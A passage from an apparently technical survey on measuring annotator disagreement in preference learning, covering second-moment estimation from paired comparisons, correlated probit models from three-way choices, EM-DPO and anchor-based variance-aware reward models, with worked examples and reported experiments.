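These two questions are enough if the developer already knows that the population is one of the two, but the general formula needs questions in all directions. For an annotator of type $(1, 0)$, the average of the directions that get a yes is $(1/\pi, 0)$, and for an annotator of type $(-1, 0)$ it is $(-1/\pi, 0)$. These averages cancel across the first population, so single answers don't show which coordinate people disagree on. Taking the outer product of each average with itself removes the sign, so both halves contribute $1/\pi^2$ to the top-left entry of the matrix and nothing to the others. Dividing by $c_2^2 = 1/\pi^2$ gives a matrix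 with 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The second population's matrix has its 1 in the bottom-right corner.

The developer now knows that a response with embedding $(1, 0)$ divides the first population but not the second, and can use this to choose between that response and $(0, 1)$.

Asking two different questions, instead of repeating one, also prevents annotators from copying their earlier answer. If some annotators always pick the response on the left, repeating a question in the same layout makes their habit look like a strong preference. With independent random directions, their contributions to $M$ average out to zero, although these annotators still make the estimate too small.

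### How many annotators the second moment takes

Each annotator's contribution is much larger than the quantity it estimates. In two dimensions, an annotator who says yes to both 45° questions contributes a matrix with entries of 4.9 and −4.9, whereas no entry of $M$ can exceed 1. In 1,000 dimensions, dividing by $c_d^2$ multiplies each contribution by about 6,300. The estimate becomes accurate only after a great many contributions cancel out.

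Ge and colleagues prove that a number of annotators on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{d}{\delta}$$

is enough to estimate $M$ to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. An error of $\varepsilon$ means that the second moment of utility is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for any response whose embedding has length 1. Apart from the extra $d$ inside the logarithm, the formula is the same as for the average type, so measuring disagreement is not fundamentally harder than measuring the average.

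The constants are larger, though. In 1,000 dimensions, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the proof guarantees success with about 85 million annotators. This guarantee is conservative, and a rough calculation of the typical error suggests that 4 million would be enough, compared with 314,000 for the average type. In ten dimensions, about 30,000 would be enough.

A small change to the formula saves most of this effort. The current formula uses only the annotators who say yes to both random questions, about a quarter of the total. The developer can instead record each answer as 1 for yes and −1 for no, multiply $q_1 q_2^{\top}$ by both answers, and divide by $4c_d^2$. The average is still $M$, but every annotator now contributes, and in 1,000 dimensions the typical requirement falls from 4 million annotators to about 1 million.

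An error of 0.1 may still be too large to be useful. Because types have length 1, their second moments along perpendicular directions add up to 1, so at most ten directions out of 1,000 can have a second moment above 0.1. If disagreement were spread evenly, each direction would have a second moment of 0.001, far below the error. With this error, the developer could detect a few major lines of disagreement, such as length or formality, but not many minor ones.

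For risk-adjusted welfare, the mean minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation, Ge and colleagues turn the error in the moments into a guarantee about the chosen response. If embeddings have length at most $B$ and both moments are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the estimated welfare of every response is off by at most

$$\sqrt{3}\,(\alpha + 1)\,B\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The response with the highest estimate therefore has welfare within twice this amount of the best available. Since $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of annotators, the bound on welfare falls only with the inverse fourth root, so halving it takes 16 times as many annotators.

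The square root in the bound comes from the standard deviation, which magnifies errors in the variance most when the true spread is close to zero. If everyone has the same utility, an error of 0.03 in the variance can shift the estimated standard deviation by about 0.17, compared with only about 0.03 if the true standard deviation is 0.5. (The estimated variance can also be negative, and the developer then has to round it up to zero.) The estimates are therefore least reliable for the responses that treat people most equally, which are the ones an inequality-averse developer is looking for.

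### From two answers to the whole distribution

Two comparisons per annotator also identify every higher moment, because the developer can ask about every possible pair of directions and, in the linear model, all the answers depend on the same types. Asking each annotator the same question twice would identify only the first two moments of the choice probabilities.

The argument is easiest to follow in two dimensions, where a type is an angle $t$ on a circle. Any distribution of angles is a combination of the waves $\cos t$, $\cos 2t$, $\cos 3t$ and so on, together with the matching sines. The population averages of all these waves determine the distribution.

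A single question measures the share of types in one half of the circle. A wave with an even number of cycles fits a whole number of them into any half circle, so its peaks and troughs cancel and it has no effect on the answers. A wave with an odd number of cycles leaves half a cycle over. The developer can therefore recover the average of every odd wave from single answers, but not the average of any even wave. The two populations of opposites in the table above differ only in their even waves.

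The second answer fills the gap, because products of odd waves contain the even ones. For example,

$$\cos^2 t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \cos 2t), \qquad \cos t\,\cos 3t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\cos 2t + \cos 4t)$$

An annotator's first answer gives an unbiased but very noisy estimate of one factor, and the second answer gives an independent estimate of the other, so the product of the two estimates is right on average. Averaging this product over annotators gives $\cos 2t$ from the first identity, $\cos 4t$ from the second, and so on for every even wave. In higher dimensions, Ge and colleagues carry out the same steps with spherical harmonics in place of the waves.

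With the whole distribution, a developer could compute Atkinson's or Kolm's formula exactly instead of approximating it. Atkinson's formula would still require positive utilities, and the linear model sets each annotator's zero by convention. The developer could also pursue other objectives, such as raising the utility of the person at the tenth percentile, which Ge and colleagues suggest as an alternative to penalising the standard deviation.

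To recover a wave from yes-or-no answers, the developer has to divide by a factor that shrinks as the number of cycles grows. In two dimensions, with $j$ cycles, the factor is $1/(j\pi)$, which is manageable. In $d$ dimensions it is on the order of $d^{-j/2}$, so dividing by it greatly magnifies noise. The table shows how the bounds on the number of annotators grow with the dimension, omitting constants and logarithms.

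| Moment to estimate | With as many comparisons per annotator as the moment's order | With two comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | $d$ | $d$ |
| 3rd | $d^2$ | $d^{11}$ |
| 4th | $d^2$ | $d^{14}$ |
| 5th | $d^3$ | $d^{17}$ |

For the $k$th moment, the exponent is $3k + 2$ with two comparisons and $k/2$, rounded up, with $k$ comparisons. The second moment is an exception in the right-hand column because the direct formula for $M$ already uses two comparisons. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for the fourth moment in ten dimensions is about 100 annotators with four comparisons each, and over 100 trillion with two. These are upper limits on what particular estimators need. Ge and colleagues don't show that every method must do so badly with two comparisons, but it would be risky to plan a dataset assuming that a much better one exists.

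Someone who needs more than the mean and variance should therefore ask each annotator for more than two comparisons. For example, the Chebyshev bound for Nash welfare requires five moments when the best-off person has nine times the utility of the worst-off. Asking each annotator for five comparisons would be a much more efficient way to estimate those moments than asking for two.

For a general welfare function, even that may not be practical. Ge and colleagues consider functions of annotators' types that never change too steeply. They show that if two populations share their first $k$ moments, the average of any such function differs between them by at most a multiple of $d/k$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. This bound is useful only when $k$ is well above $d$. For embeddings with thousands of dimensions, calling welfare "identifiable" therefore means little more than that the information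 exists in principle.

### An older way to manage with one answer

Econometricians found the same gap between odd and even waves when they studied consumers who each make one yes-or-no choice. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, show that single choices identify the odd part of the distribution of tastes but not the even part. Following Ichimura and Thompson, they assume that all types lie in one half of the space, which lets one choice per person identify the whole distribution. This assumption is often reasonable for purchases, because hardly anyone prefers to pay more.

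A developer could make the same assumption if every annotator values accuracy at least slightly, as in the running example. Gautier and Kitamura point out that the assumption is partly testable, because the data can contradict it. With two comparisons per annotator, the developer doesn't need the assumption. This matters for topics such as politics or religion, where some annotators may want the opposite of what others want in almost every respect.

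They also warn that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that tiny errors in the measured choice frequencies can produce very large errors in the estimated distribution. They control these errors by smoothing, which leaves out the waves with the most cycles. Ge and colleagues' method involves the same kind of inversion, so a developer who wanted the full distribution from two comparisons would probably have to smooth too, and would lose fine detail such as a small group with unusual tastes.

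### When answers contain errors

The main theorems assume that annotators always choose the response with the higher utility, which the 68% retest rate makes hard to believe. In an appendix, Ge and colleagues extend the results to annotators who say yes with probability $\psi(\theta \cdot q)$, where $\psi$ can be the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. The argument about symmetry still works, so averaging the directions that get a yes still gives a multiple of $\theta$. Only the multiple changes:

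$$c_d(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\psi(\theta \cdot q)\,(\theta \cdot q)\big]$$

Two noisy comparisons per annotator are therefore still enough to identify the whole distribution, including its second moment, as long as an annotator's errors on the two questions are independent.

The multiple shrinks as answers get noisier, and estimating $M$ requires dividing by its square. In ten dimensions, under the Bradley–Terry model with questions of length 1, the multiple falls from 0.129 to 0.025, so reaching the same accuracy takes nearly 800 times as many annotators. In 1,000 dimensions it takes about 6 million times as many, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given type. The typical utility difference is then about 0.03, and annotators choose the response they prefer about 50.8% of the time. The developer can reduce this penalty by choosing pairs of responses that differ more,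 which makes annotators' choices more consistent. But the bound in the main theorem describes the best case, and real data will require more annotators, perhaps many more.

A developer doesn't have to know exactly how noisy the answers are if $\psi$ is the same for everyone. When types have length 1, the diagonal entries of $M$ add up to 1, so the developer can compute the matrix without the constant and then rescale it.

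Rescaling doesn't help if annotators differ in consistency. Each annotator's contribution to the estimated disagreement is proportional to the square of their constant, so someone whose constant is twice as large counts four times as much. Careful annotators and those with strong feelings would then have more influence on $M$ than the rest.

The independence of errors is also questionable when both answers come from one sitting. An annotator who is tired or impatient may favour short responses in both comparisons and feel differently the next day. The formula counts that mood as part of the annotator's type, so it overstates long-run disagreement among annotators. Putting the two comparisons on different days would help, but some annotators wouldn't return for the second.

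### Questions that point in every direction

Halpern and colleagues describe the requirements for the two-comparison result as "mild structural conditions". They are mild mathematically, but collecting data that satisfies them would be hard. Developers usually compare responses that a language model wrote to the same prompt, and these tend to differ in a limited number of ways. For example, they may vary a lot in length and formatting but very little in religious outlook. An embedding with thousands of dimensions has many directions in which no natural pair of responses differs.

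In two dimensions, if the developer asks only the two questions at 45° above and below the axis, every type within 45° of $(1, 0)$ says yes to both. A population split between $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ then gives the same answers as one split between $(0.87, 0.5)$ and $(-0.87, -0.5)$, so the developer can't tell which population it has, however many annotators it asks. But a response with embedding $(0, 1)$ has a variance in utility of 0 in the first population and 0.25 in the second.

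Directions in which the responses never differ can distort the estimate in the other directions. Suppose types have a third coordinate, for humour, and no two responses in the dataset differ in it. Annotators with types $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ both have length 1 and answer every question identically, but a response with embedding $(1, 0, 0)$ is worth 1 to the first annotator and 0.6 to the second. A developer who ignores the third coordinate and assumes that the first two have length 1 will treat these annotators as equally affected, and will overestimate the second moment for any population that contains the second type.

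When the questions cover every direction but some more often than others, the developer can correct for this by giving more weight to answers about the rarer directions. Gautier and Kitamura do this by dividing each answer by an estimate of how common its question is, with a floor on the estimate so that very rare questions don't dominate. The correction works best in a few dimensions. In hundreds, almost every question is unlike all the others, so the developer can't reliably estimate how common it is. The correction also can't make up for questions that nobody asked. Gautier and Kitamura's condition rules out characteristics that take only a few values or stay within fixed limits, as most measurable features of a text do.

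Ge and colleagues list learning from a restricted set of questions as an open problem and call for data collection that doesn't favour some directions over others. One option would be to reduce the embedding to a handful of features, write pairs of responses that differ in chosen combinations of them, and estimate disagreement on those features alone. This would also require fewer annotators. The risk, as the humour example shows, is that the chosen features might leave out something people care about.

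Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to add a first-order correction to direct preference optimization, so that training comes closer to maximising average utility. The correction needs only a second label from the same person for each comparison. They do not try to recover the distribution of types.

Shirali and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to conflict with computing inequality-averse welfare from comparisons. Under weak conditions, if a rule for combining utilities ranks responses the same way for every set of utilities consistent with people's preferences, it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes Nash welfare and the utility of the worst-off person. Ge and colleagues' result is compatible with the theorem because the linear model allows far fewer sets of utilities. It fixes the length of every type and a zero for every annotator, which removes the freedom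 the theorem depends on.

The paper by Ge and colleagues contains theorems and proofs but no experiment on real or simulated annotators. A first test would not need new data, because it could use Aouad and colleagues' 200 simulated people, who have known linear utilities and thousands of realistic pairs of responses to compare. Researchers could draw two noisy comparisons per person, estimate $M$, and check whether the responses with the highest estimated risk-adjusted welfare are the right ones.

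## Choosing the best of three responses

A developer can also detect disagreement from a single choice per annotator, by offering three responses instead of two. Suppose a question has a short, a medium and a long response. Half the annotators value them at −1, 0 and 1, and the other half at 1, 0 and −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Now suppose each annotator picks the best of the three. In the usual extension of the model, the probability of choosing a response is proportional to $e^{u}$, where $u$ is the annotator's utility for it. An indifferent population picks the medium response 33.3% of the time, but the divided population picks it only 24.5% of the time, because each half has a response it likes better.

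No single shared reward can produce this pattern. Under one reward, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, so if people split evenly between every pair of three options, they must split into equal thirds when offered all three. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a standard counterexample, half of all travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and travellers split evenly over which of two companies runs the better red bus. The property implies that two thirds will take a red bus when all three buses are available, but in reality the half who prefer blue would still take the blue one.

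### Jointly normal utilities

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, drop this property by using the correlated probit model. For a fixed list of $n$ responses, it treats each annotator's $n$ utilities as one draw from a joint normal distribution. The mean vector $\mu$ holds the average utility of each response. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds each response's variance and each pair's covariance, which is positive if people who like one response tend to like the other. Annotators always choose the option with the highest utility in their draw.

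Choices cannot determine all of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so Cherapanamjeri and colleagues impose two normalisations. They make each annotator's utilities sum to zero across the list, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1. This removes any information about how satisfied a person is with the responses as a whole. They also make the variances sum to $n$, which removes information about the overall strength of preferences, since a population whose preferences were all ten times as strong would make the same choices. An inequality-averse welfare function therefore cannot use these variances directly.

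Even with these normalisations, pairwise comparisons are not enough. The win rate for responses $i$ and $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the utility difference and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the covariance. If they differ, each win rate reveals only a ratio. An average difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 produces the same 69% as an average difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ on three or more responses, infinitely many other normalised pairs of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ give exactly the same win rates. A count of unknowns suggests why. Ten responses have 45 pairwise win rates, but the normalised model has 53 free parameters.

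### Six slices of a plane

The proof that three-way data are enough begins with the case of three responses. An annotator's three utilities sum to zero, so two of them determine the third, and each annotator can be plotted as a point on a plane. For each pair of responses, the points where the two utilities are equal form a line through the origin. These three lines divide the plane into six slices, one for each possible ranking, and the share of annotators in a slice is the share who give that ranking.

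The annotators form an elliptical cloud on the plane. The proof stretches the plane until the cloud is round. This tilts the lines, but no annotator crosses one, so the share of annotators in each region stays the same. The win rate for a pair now gives the distance from the cloud's centre to that pair's line. For two lines at known distances, the share of annotators in a region between them depends only on the angle at which the lines meet, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that each share corresponds to exactly one angle. The angles determine how the plane was stretched, which gives the covariance matrix up to an overall scale. The distances then give the means.

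If the means are equal, the lines cross at the centre of the cloud, so each slice's share is its angle divided by 360°. The three responses can then be drawn as the corners of a triangle in which each side's length is the standard deviation of the utility difference between the two responses it joins. The angle at each corner is 180° minus 360° times the share of annotators who choose that response.

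Suppose 15% choose the medium answer and 42.5% choose each of the others. The triangle's angle is 126° at the medium answer and 27° at each of the others, so the side joining the short and long answers is about 1.8 times as long as either of the other two. After normalisation, the variance is 0.16 for the medium answer and 1.42 for each of the others. If each response were chosen a third of the time, the triangle would be equilateral and all three variances would be 1.

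With unequal means, best-of-three choices among only three responses would not be enough. They supply two independent numbers, because the third share follows from the other two, while the model has four unknowns. The proof therefore uses the shares of full rankings, which the developer can calculate by adding ordinary comparisons:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three})$$

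The comparisons and the three-way choices can come from different people. Alternatively, each annotator can rank all three responses.

For longer lists, the developer solves each triple separately and then stitches the results together. Each triple has its own unknown scale, but two triples that share a pair of responses must agree on the standard deviation of that pair's utility difference. This fixes one scale relative to the other, and a chain of overlapping triples extends it to the whole list. Because each annotator's utilities sum to zero, the variance of response $i$ then follows from the spreads of the differences:

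$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_{ij}^2 - \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{j,k} s_{jk}^2$$

### How many answers a list of responses needs

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates every mean, variance and covariance to within $\varepsilon$ from on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ three-way rankings, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on $n$ and $\varepsilon$. But the upper bound includes the factor $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the share of annotators who give the rarest ranking of any triple. Since there are six rankings, $\gamma$ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least $10^{18}$. The guarantee therefore can't be used to plan a dataset, although the algorithm may need far less data in practice.

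The lower bound is more informative. If the average variance is 1, a developer must include each pair of responses in about 300 questions to be 95% sure of estimating every entry of the covariance matrix to within 0.0125. A list of 100 responses has 4,950 pairs, and each three-way question covers three pairs, so the developer needs roughly 500,000 answers.

In RLHF, an item on the list is a response together with its prompt. Annotators normally choose among responses to one prompt, so their choices would show how tastes for those responses are related to each other, but not to tastes for responses to other prompts. Each prompt would also have its own unknown scale, so a developer could see which responses to a prompt are the most divisive, but not whether one prompt divides people more than another does. Connecting prompts requires a further assumption, such as the linear utility model.

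### Experiments with sushi, jokes and films

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well different models predict a person's choice between two items, given that person's ranking of four others. The table gives the median accuracy. The shared-reward model extends the Bradley–Terry model to several options.

| Data | Shared reward | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
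| Simulated, equal means, random covariance | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Simulated, random means and covariance | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Sushi, with every person ranking every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix, most-rated films | 61% | 56% | 61% |
| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59% | 55% | 59% |

The simulation results match the theory's predictions. With equal means, the probit model trained on pairs does little better than guessing. Its estimates also include correlations that do not exist and depend on where training starts. When the means differ, it comes much closer to the best-of-three model.

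On real data, best-of-three training always beats pairwise training of the same model, but it hardly improves on a model with a single shared reward. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to strong average preferences in these datasets, which mean that modelling the covariance adds little. The estimated correlations still look sensible, with 0.57 between the two *Kill Bill* films and −0.45 between *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation*. The researchers derived all the three-way choices from ratings and rankings, since none of the datasets contains actual ones.

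The covariance matters more when people will choose for themselves from a menu. If the goal is to pick the two kinds of sushi that maximise the average utility of each person's favourite on the menu, the shared-reward model gives two kinds of tuna. The best-of-three model replaces the fatty tuna with sea urchin. People's opinions of sea urchin vary widely, but it appeals to those who like tuna less, so more people find a favourite on the menu. A developer who had to serve everyone the same dish and cared about inequality would use the same estimates but count sea urchin's high variance against it.

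### One answer per annotator

The normal distribution is a strong assumption because it rules out a population that splits into camps. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) avoids it by using linear utilities and Bradley–Terry noise. Single comparisons still do not identify the distribution of annotator types, because annotators with exactly opposite preferences cancel out. But if each annotator picks the best of three or more responses, the entire distribution is identifiable.

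The theorem by Chidambaram and colleagues requires only one answer from each annotator, a first choice rather than a full ranking, although more answers are allowed. Halpern and colleagues summarise this theorem and the one by Ge and colleagues together as needing two comparisons per annotator, but that describes only the latter.

A short calculation shows what the third option adds. Let $v_1$ be an annotator's utility for the first response minus that annotator's average utility for all three, and let $\overline{v^2}$ be the average of the three squared deviations. If the deviations are small, the probability of choosing the first response is approximately

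$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + v_1 + \frac{v_1^2 - \overline{v^2}}{2}\right)$$

Averaging over annotators turns the squares into second moments. With only two options, the deviations are equal and opposite, so $v_1^2$ equals $\overline{v^2}$ and the squared term vanishes. With three options, the term generally remains, but it can vanish for a particular triple. For example, if three equally large camps each favour a different response by the same amount, every response wins a third of the choices, as it would if all annotators were indifferent. The developer then needs other triples and the linear model to connect them.

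Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) originally proved the theorem for consumers choosing between products. It has three main conditions besides the form of the choice model:

- The moments of the type distribution must not grow too fast, which holds for most common distributions.
- The responses an annotator sees must be unrelated to the annotator's type.
- The embeddings must vary in every direction, though only within a small region around zero.

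The last condition is weaker because the proof doesn't need extreme responses, but small differences in utility provide very little information. In the example with short, medium and long answers, about 110 annotators are enough for the share choosing the medium answer to fall below one third by twice its standard error. If all the utilities were a tenth as large, this would take about 720,000 annotators.

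### Training a model for each hidden group

A developer who knows the distribution of types still needs a way to train a language model. Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which combines direct preference optimization (DPO) with expectation–maximisation, a standard technique for data from unlabelled groups. The developer chooses a number of groups and makes one copy of the language model for each. The method then alternates between two steps.

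1. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each group. This is proportional to the group's estimated size multiplied by the probability that the group's model assigns to the annotator's recorded choices.
2. Re-estimate the group sizes by averaging these probabilities, then retrain each group's model on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator by the probability of belonging to that group.

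Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and an annotator makes a choice that has a probability of 0.8 under the first group's model and 0.4 under the second's. After this one answer, the annotator belongs to the first group with a probability of 67%. After five such answers, the probability rises to 97%. A developer may therefore be able to learn the make-up of a population from one answer per person while remaining unsure which group each person belongs to.

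Chidambaram and colleagues train one model for everyone by minimising the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own model minus the reward it gets from the shared one. In practice, they repeatedly give more weight to the groups with the most regret and retrain. Minimising the largest regret has an advantage over maximising the lowest utility. Regret depends only on differences within a group, so the unknown zero point of each group's utility cancels out, although the unit does not. Regret also measures what a group loses relative to its own best case, so a contented group that loses 2 counts for more than a miserable group that loses 1.

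Chidambaram and colleagues ran an experiment using phrases that describe personality traits. They simulated three types of annotator, two of them exact opposites, and took one answer from each annotator. The table shows how often the best model for each type predicted that type's preferences.

| Method | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
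| EM-DPO, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate training with known types | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Adding a third response improved accuracy for the two opposed types, as the theorem would suggest, but their accuracy remained much closer to chance than to the accuracy possible when types are known. Part of the gain could come from a three-way choice containing more information than a pairwise comparison. However, accuracy did not improve for the third type, which had no opposite in the population.

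The other experiment simulated survey respondents from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 comparison questions. The largest regret of any group was 1.73 with the shared model trained to minimise it, 3.18 with ordinary DPO and 3.54 with an even mixture of the groups' models. In the personality experiment the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These results support the method for combining models, but they don't test whether three options are better than two. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, and that expectation–maximisation can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor guess.

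### One three-way choice or two comparisons

In a three-way choice, an annotator reads one prompt and three responses and makes one decision, whereas two comparisons on different prompts involve two prompts, four responses and two decisions. The three-way choice takes less reading, but the annotator must keep three texts in mind at once. Neither group of researchers collected three-way choices from people, so their experiments don't show how much longer these choices take or how many more mistakes annotators make.

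Two comparisons per annotator can be much more informative than one three-way choice. Suppose the annotators who are divided over length compare a long answer with a short one on each of two prompts, and feel equally strongly both times. Each would choose the same length twice with probability 79%, compared with 50% if nobody cared about length. About a dozen annotators would be enough to detect this difference, compared with about 110 if each made one three-way choice.

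Three-way choices can be completely anonymous, because the developer doesn't have to record which choices came from the same person. The developer also doesn't have to worry that one person's mood affected two choices. But the developer has to trust the formula for how people choose among three options. If unsure annotators tend to pick the medium response as a safe compromise, its share will rise and the population will seem less divided than it is.

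Some developers may already have suitable data. For example, the rankings used to train InstructGPT contain at least four triples for each prompt. But a reward model trained only on the pairs within a ranking does not use the information about disagreement that the triples contain.

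## Graded answers, anchors and response times

A comparison shows which response an annotator prefers but not by how much. Feedback that also indicates the strength of the preference can let a developer measure disagreement from one answer per annotator, without recording who gave it. Annotators may indicate strength deliberately, by grading a response or calling it "much better", or unintentionally, by deciding quickly.

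### Reward models with a variance

Before collecting anything new, a developer might try to extract the spread of utilities from ordinary comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, in the same paper as their Borda result. Their method, distributional preference learning, replaces each response's single reward with a probability distribution. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. It treats the utilities of the two responses in a comparison as independent draws from normal distributions, so

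$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - m'}{\sqrt{s^2 + s'^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives each response a probability for every level on a list of evenly spaced utilities.

Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted to warn developers about disagreement that a single reward would hide. They tested their method on preference data from Anthropic, in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The share of the total variation in utility that came from differences between the responses' means was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method had detected a conflict between the two standards, although the combined data did not show which standard applied to which comparison.

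They also used the spread as a safety signal on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The mean-and-variance model preferred it 30.5% of the time when it ranked answers by their means, and 20.3% when it also penalised their spread.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine the size of this spread. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves every win rate unchanged, because the constant cancels in the win-rate formula. Halving every number in the table below, however, reverses the ranking under Kolm's formula, which for normal utilities is exactly $m - \kappa s^2/2$.

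| | Response F: mean, standard deviation | Response G: mean, standard deviation | F beats G | Kolm, $\kappa = 1$: F | Kolm, $\kappa = 1$: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 2, 1.2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 65% | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| Half the scale | 1, 0.6 | 0.75, 0.25 | 65% | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Risk-adjusted welfare, the mean minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation, avoids this problem because halving the scale halves every score. But it still requires the relative sizes of the standard deviations, and comparisons may not reveal even those, for example when all the means are equal.

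The assumption of independent draws is also doubtful, because the same annotator judges both responses, and someone who likes one may tend to like the other. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' probit model allows for such correlations, but win rates can't determine its covariance matrix. Variances learned from comparisons alone therefore depend partly on the independence assumption. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the means and standard deviations learned this way were strongly correlated.

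### Two thresholds for each response

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, which they call anchors. One label records whether the response's utility reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$, and the other records whether it reaches a high threshold $\tau_2$. In practice, the labels might record whether a response is acceptable and whether it is excellent.

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of annotators who say that the response passes each threshold. If utilities are normally distributed, then

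$$q_1 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \tau_1}{s}\right), \qquad q_2 = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \tau_2}{s}\right)$$

Let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$ be the corresponding points on the standard normal scale. Then $m - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $m - \tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates $m$, which gives

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

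For example, if the thresholds are 1 and 3, and 84.1% of annotators say a response passes the first and 15.9% say it passes the second, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so the standard deviation is $2/2 = 1$ and the mean is $1 + 1 = 2$. If the shares for another response are 97.7% and 2.3%, then $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = -2$, so the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is $2/4 = 0.5$.

The calculation doesn't use comparisons, and each label can come from a different anonymous person. The developer fixes the zero and the unit of utility by assigning the thresholds the values 1 and 3. This makes Atkinson's and Kolm's formulas usable, provided the thresholds mean the same thing to everyone. The spread also includes momentary errors, which the formula counts as disagreement.

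The thresholds should be neither too close together nor too extreme. Suppose the true mean is 2, the true standard deviation is 1, and sampling error moves each measured share one percentage point towards 50%. The estimated standard deviation is 1.04 with thresholds at 1 and 3, but about 1.3 with thresholds at 1.9 and 2.1. Extreme thresholds are uninformative because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

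The normal distribution is a strong assumption here, and it can hide inequality when it is wrong. Response C gives 80% of annotators a utility of 2.5 and the rest 0. With thresholds at 1 and 3, 80% say it passes the first and nobody says it passes the second. As the second share approaches zero, the formula's estimates approach a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, whereas the true values are 2 and 1. The response would therefore appear to treat everyone equally, even though a fifth of annotators have a utility of 0. More thresholds would solve this, because the shares that pass a fine enough series of them reveal the whole distribution, whatever its shape.

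### What the anchor experiments measured

Fang and colleagues tested their method on four datasets with several judgements of each comparison. They trained reward models of three sizes to predict the share of annotators who preferred each response. The table shows how often the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

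| Training data | Single reward | Mean and variance, no anchors | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

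The gains are large for MultiPref and small elsewhere. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the anchored models were never more than 1.3 percentage points better than the single-reward model. In larger models, with eight billion parameters, anchors also helped with MultiPref data, raising RewardBench accuracy from 78.3% to between 80.7% and 83.1%, but made almost no difference with HelpSteer2 data.

The anchor labels came from other models, not people. Skywork is a reward model, and the two DeepSeek language models acted as judges, scoring each response on six qualities such as accuracy, completeness and safety. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each source's scores. On RewardBench, Skywork was 93.1% accurate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7%. The anchored models may therefore have improved simply by learning from more accurate judges. None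 of the baseline models used the judges' scores, so the experiment can't separate this benefit from the benefit of identifying the variance.

It is also unclear whose variance the models learned. A single judge gives each response one score, so the share of scores that pass a threshold is always 0 or 1. A reward model can still fit a positive standard deviation, but only because it cannot perfectly predict the judge's score from the text. This part of the spread measures uncertainty about one judge's score rather than disagreement among annotators. Human disagreement enters only through the comparisons, and in PersonalLLM those also come from reward models, ten of them, rather than people.

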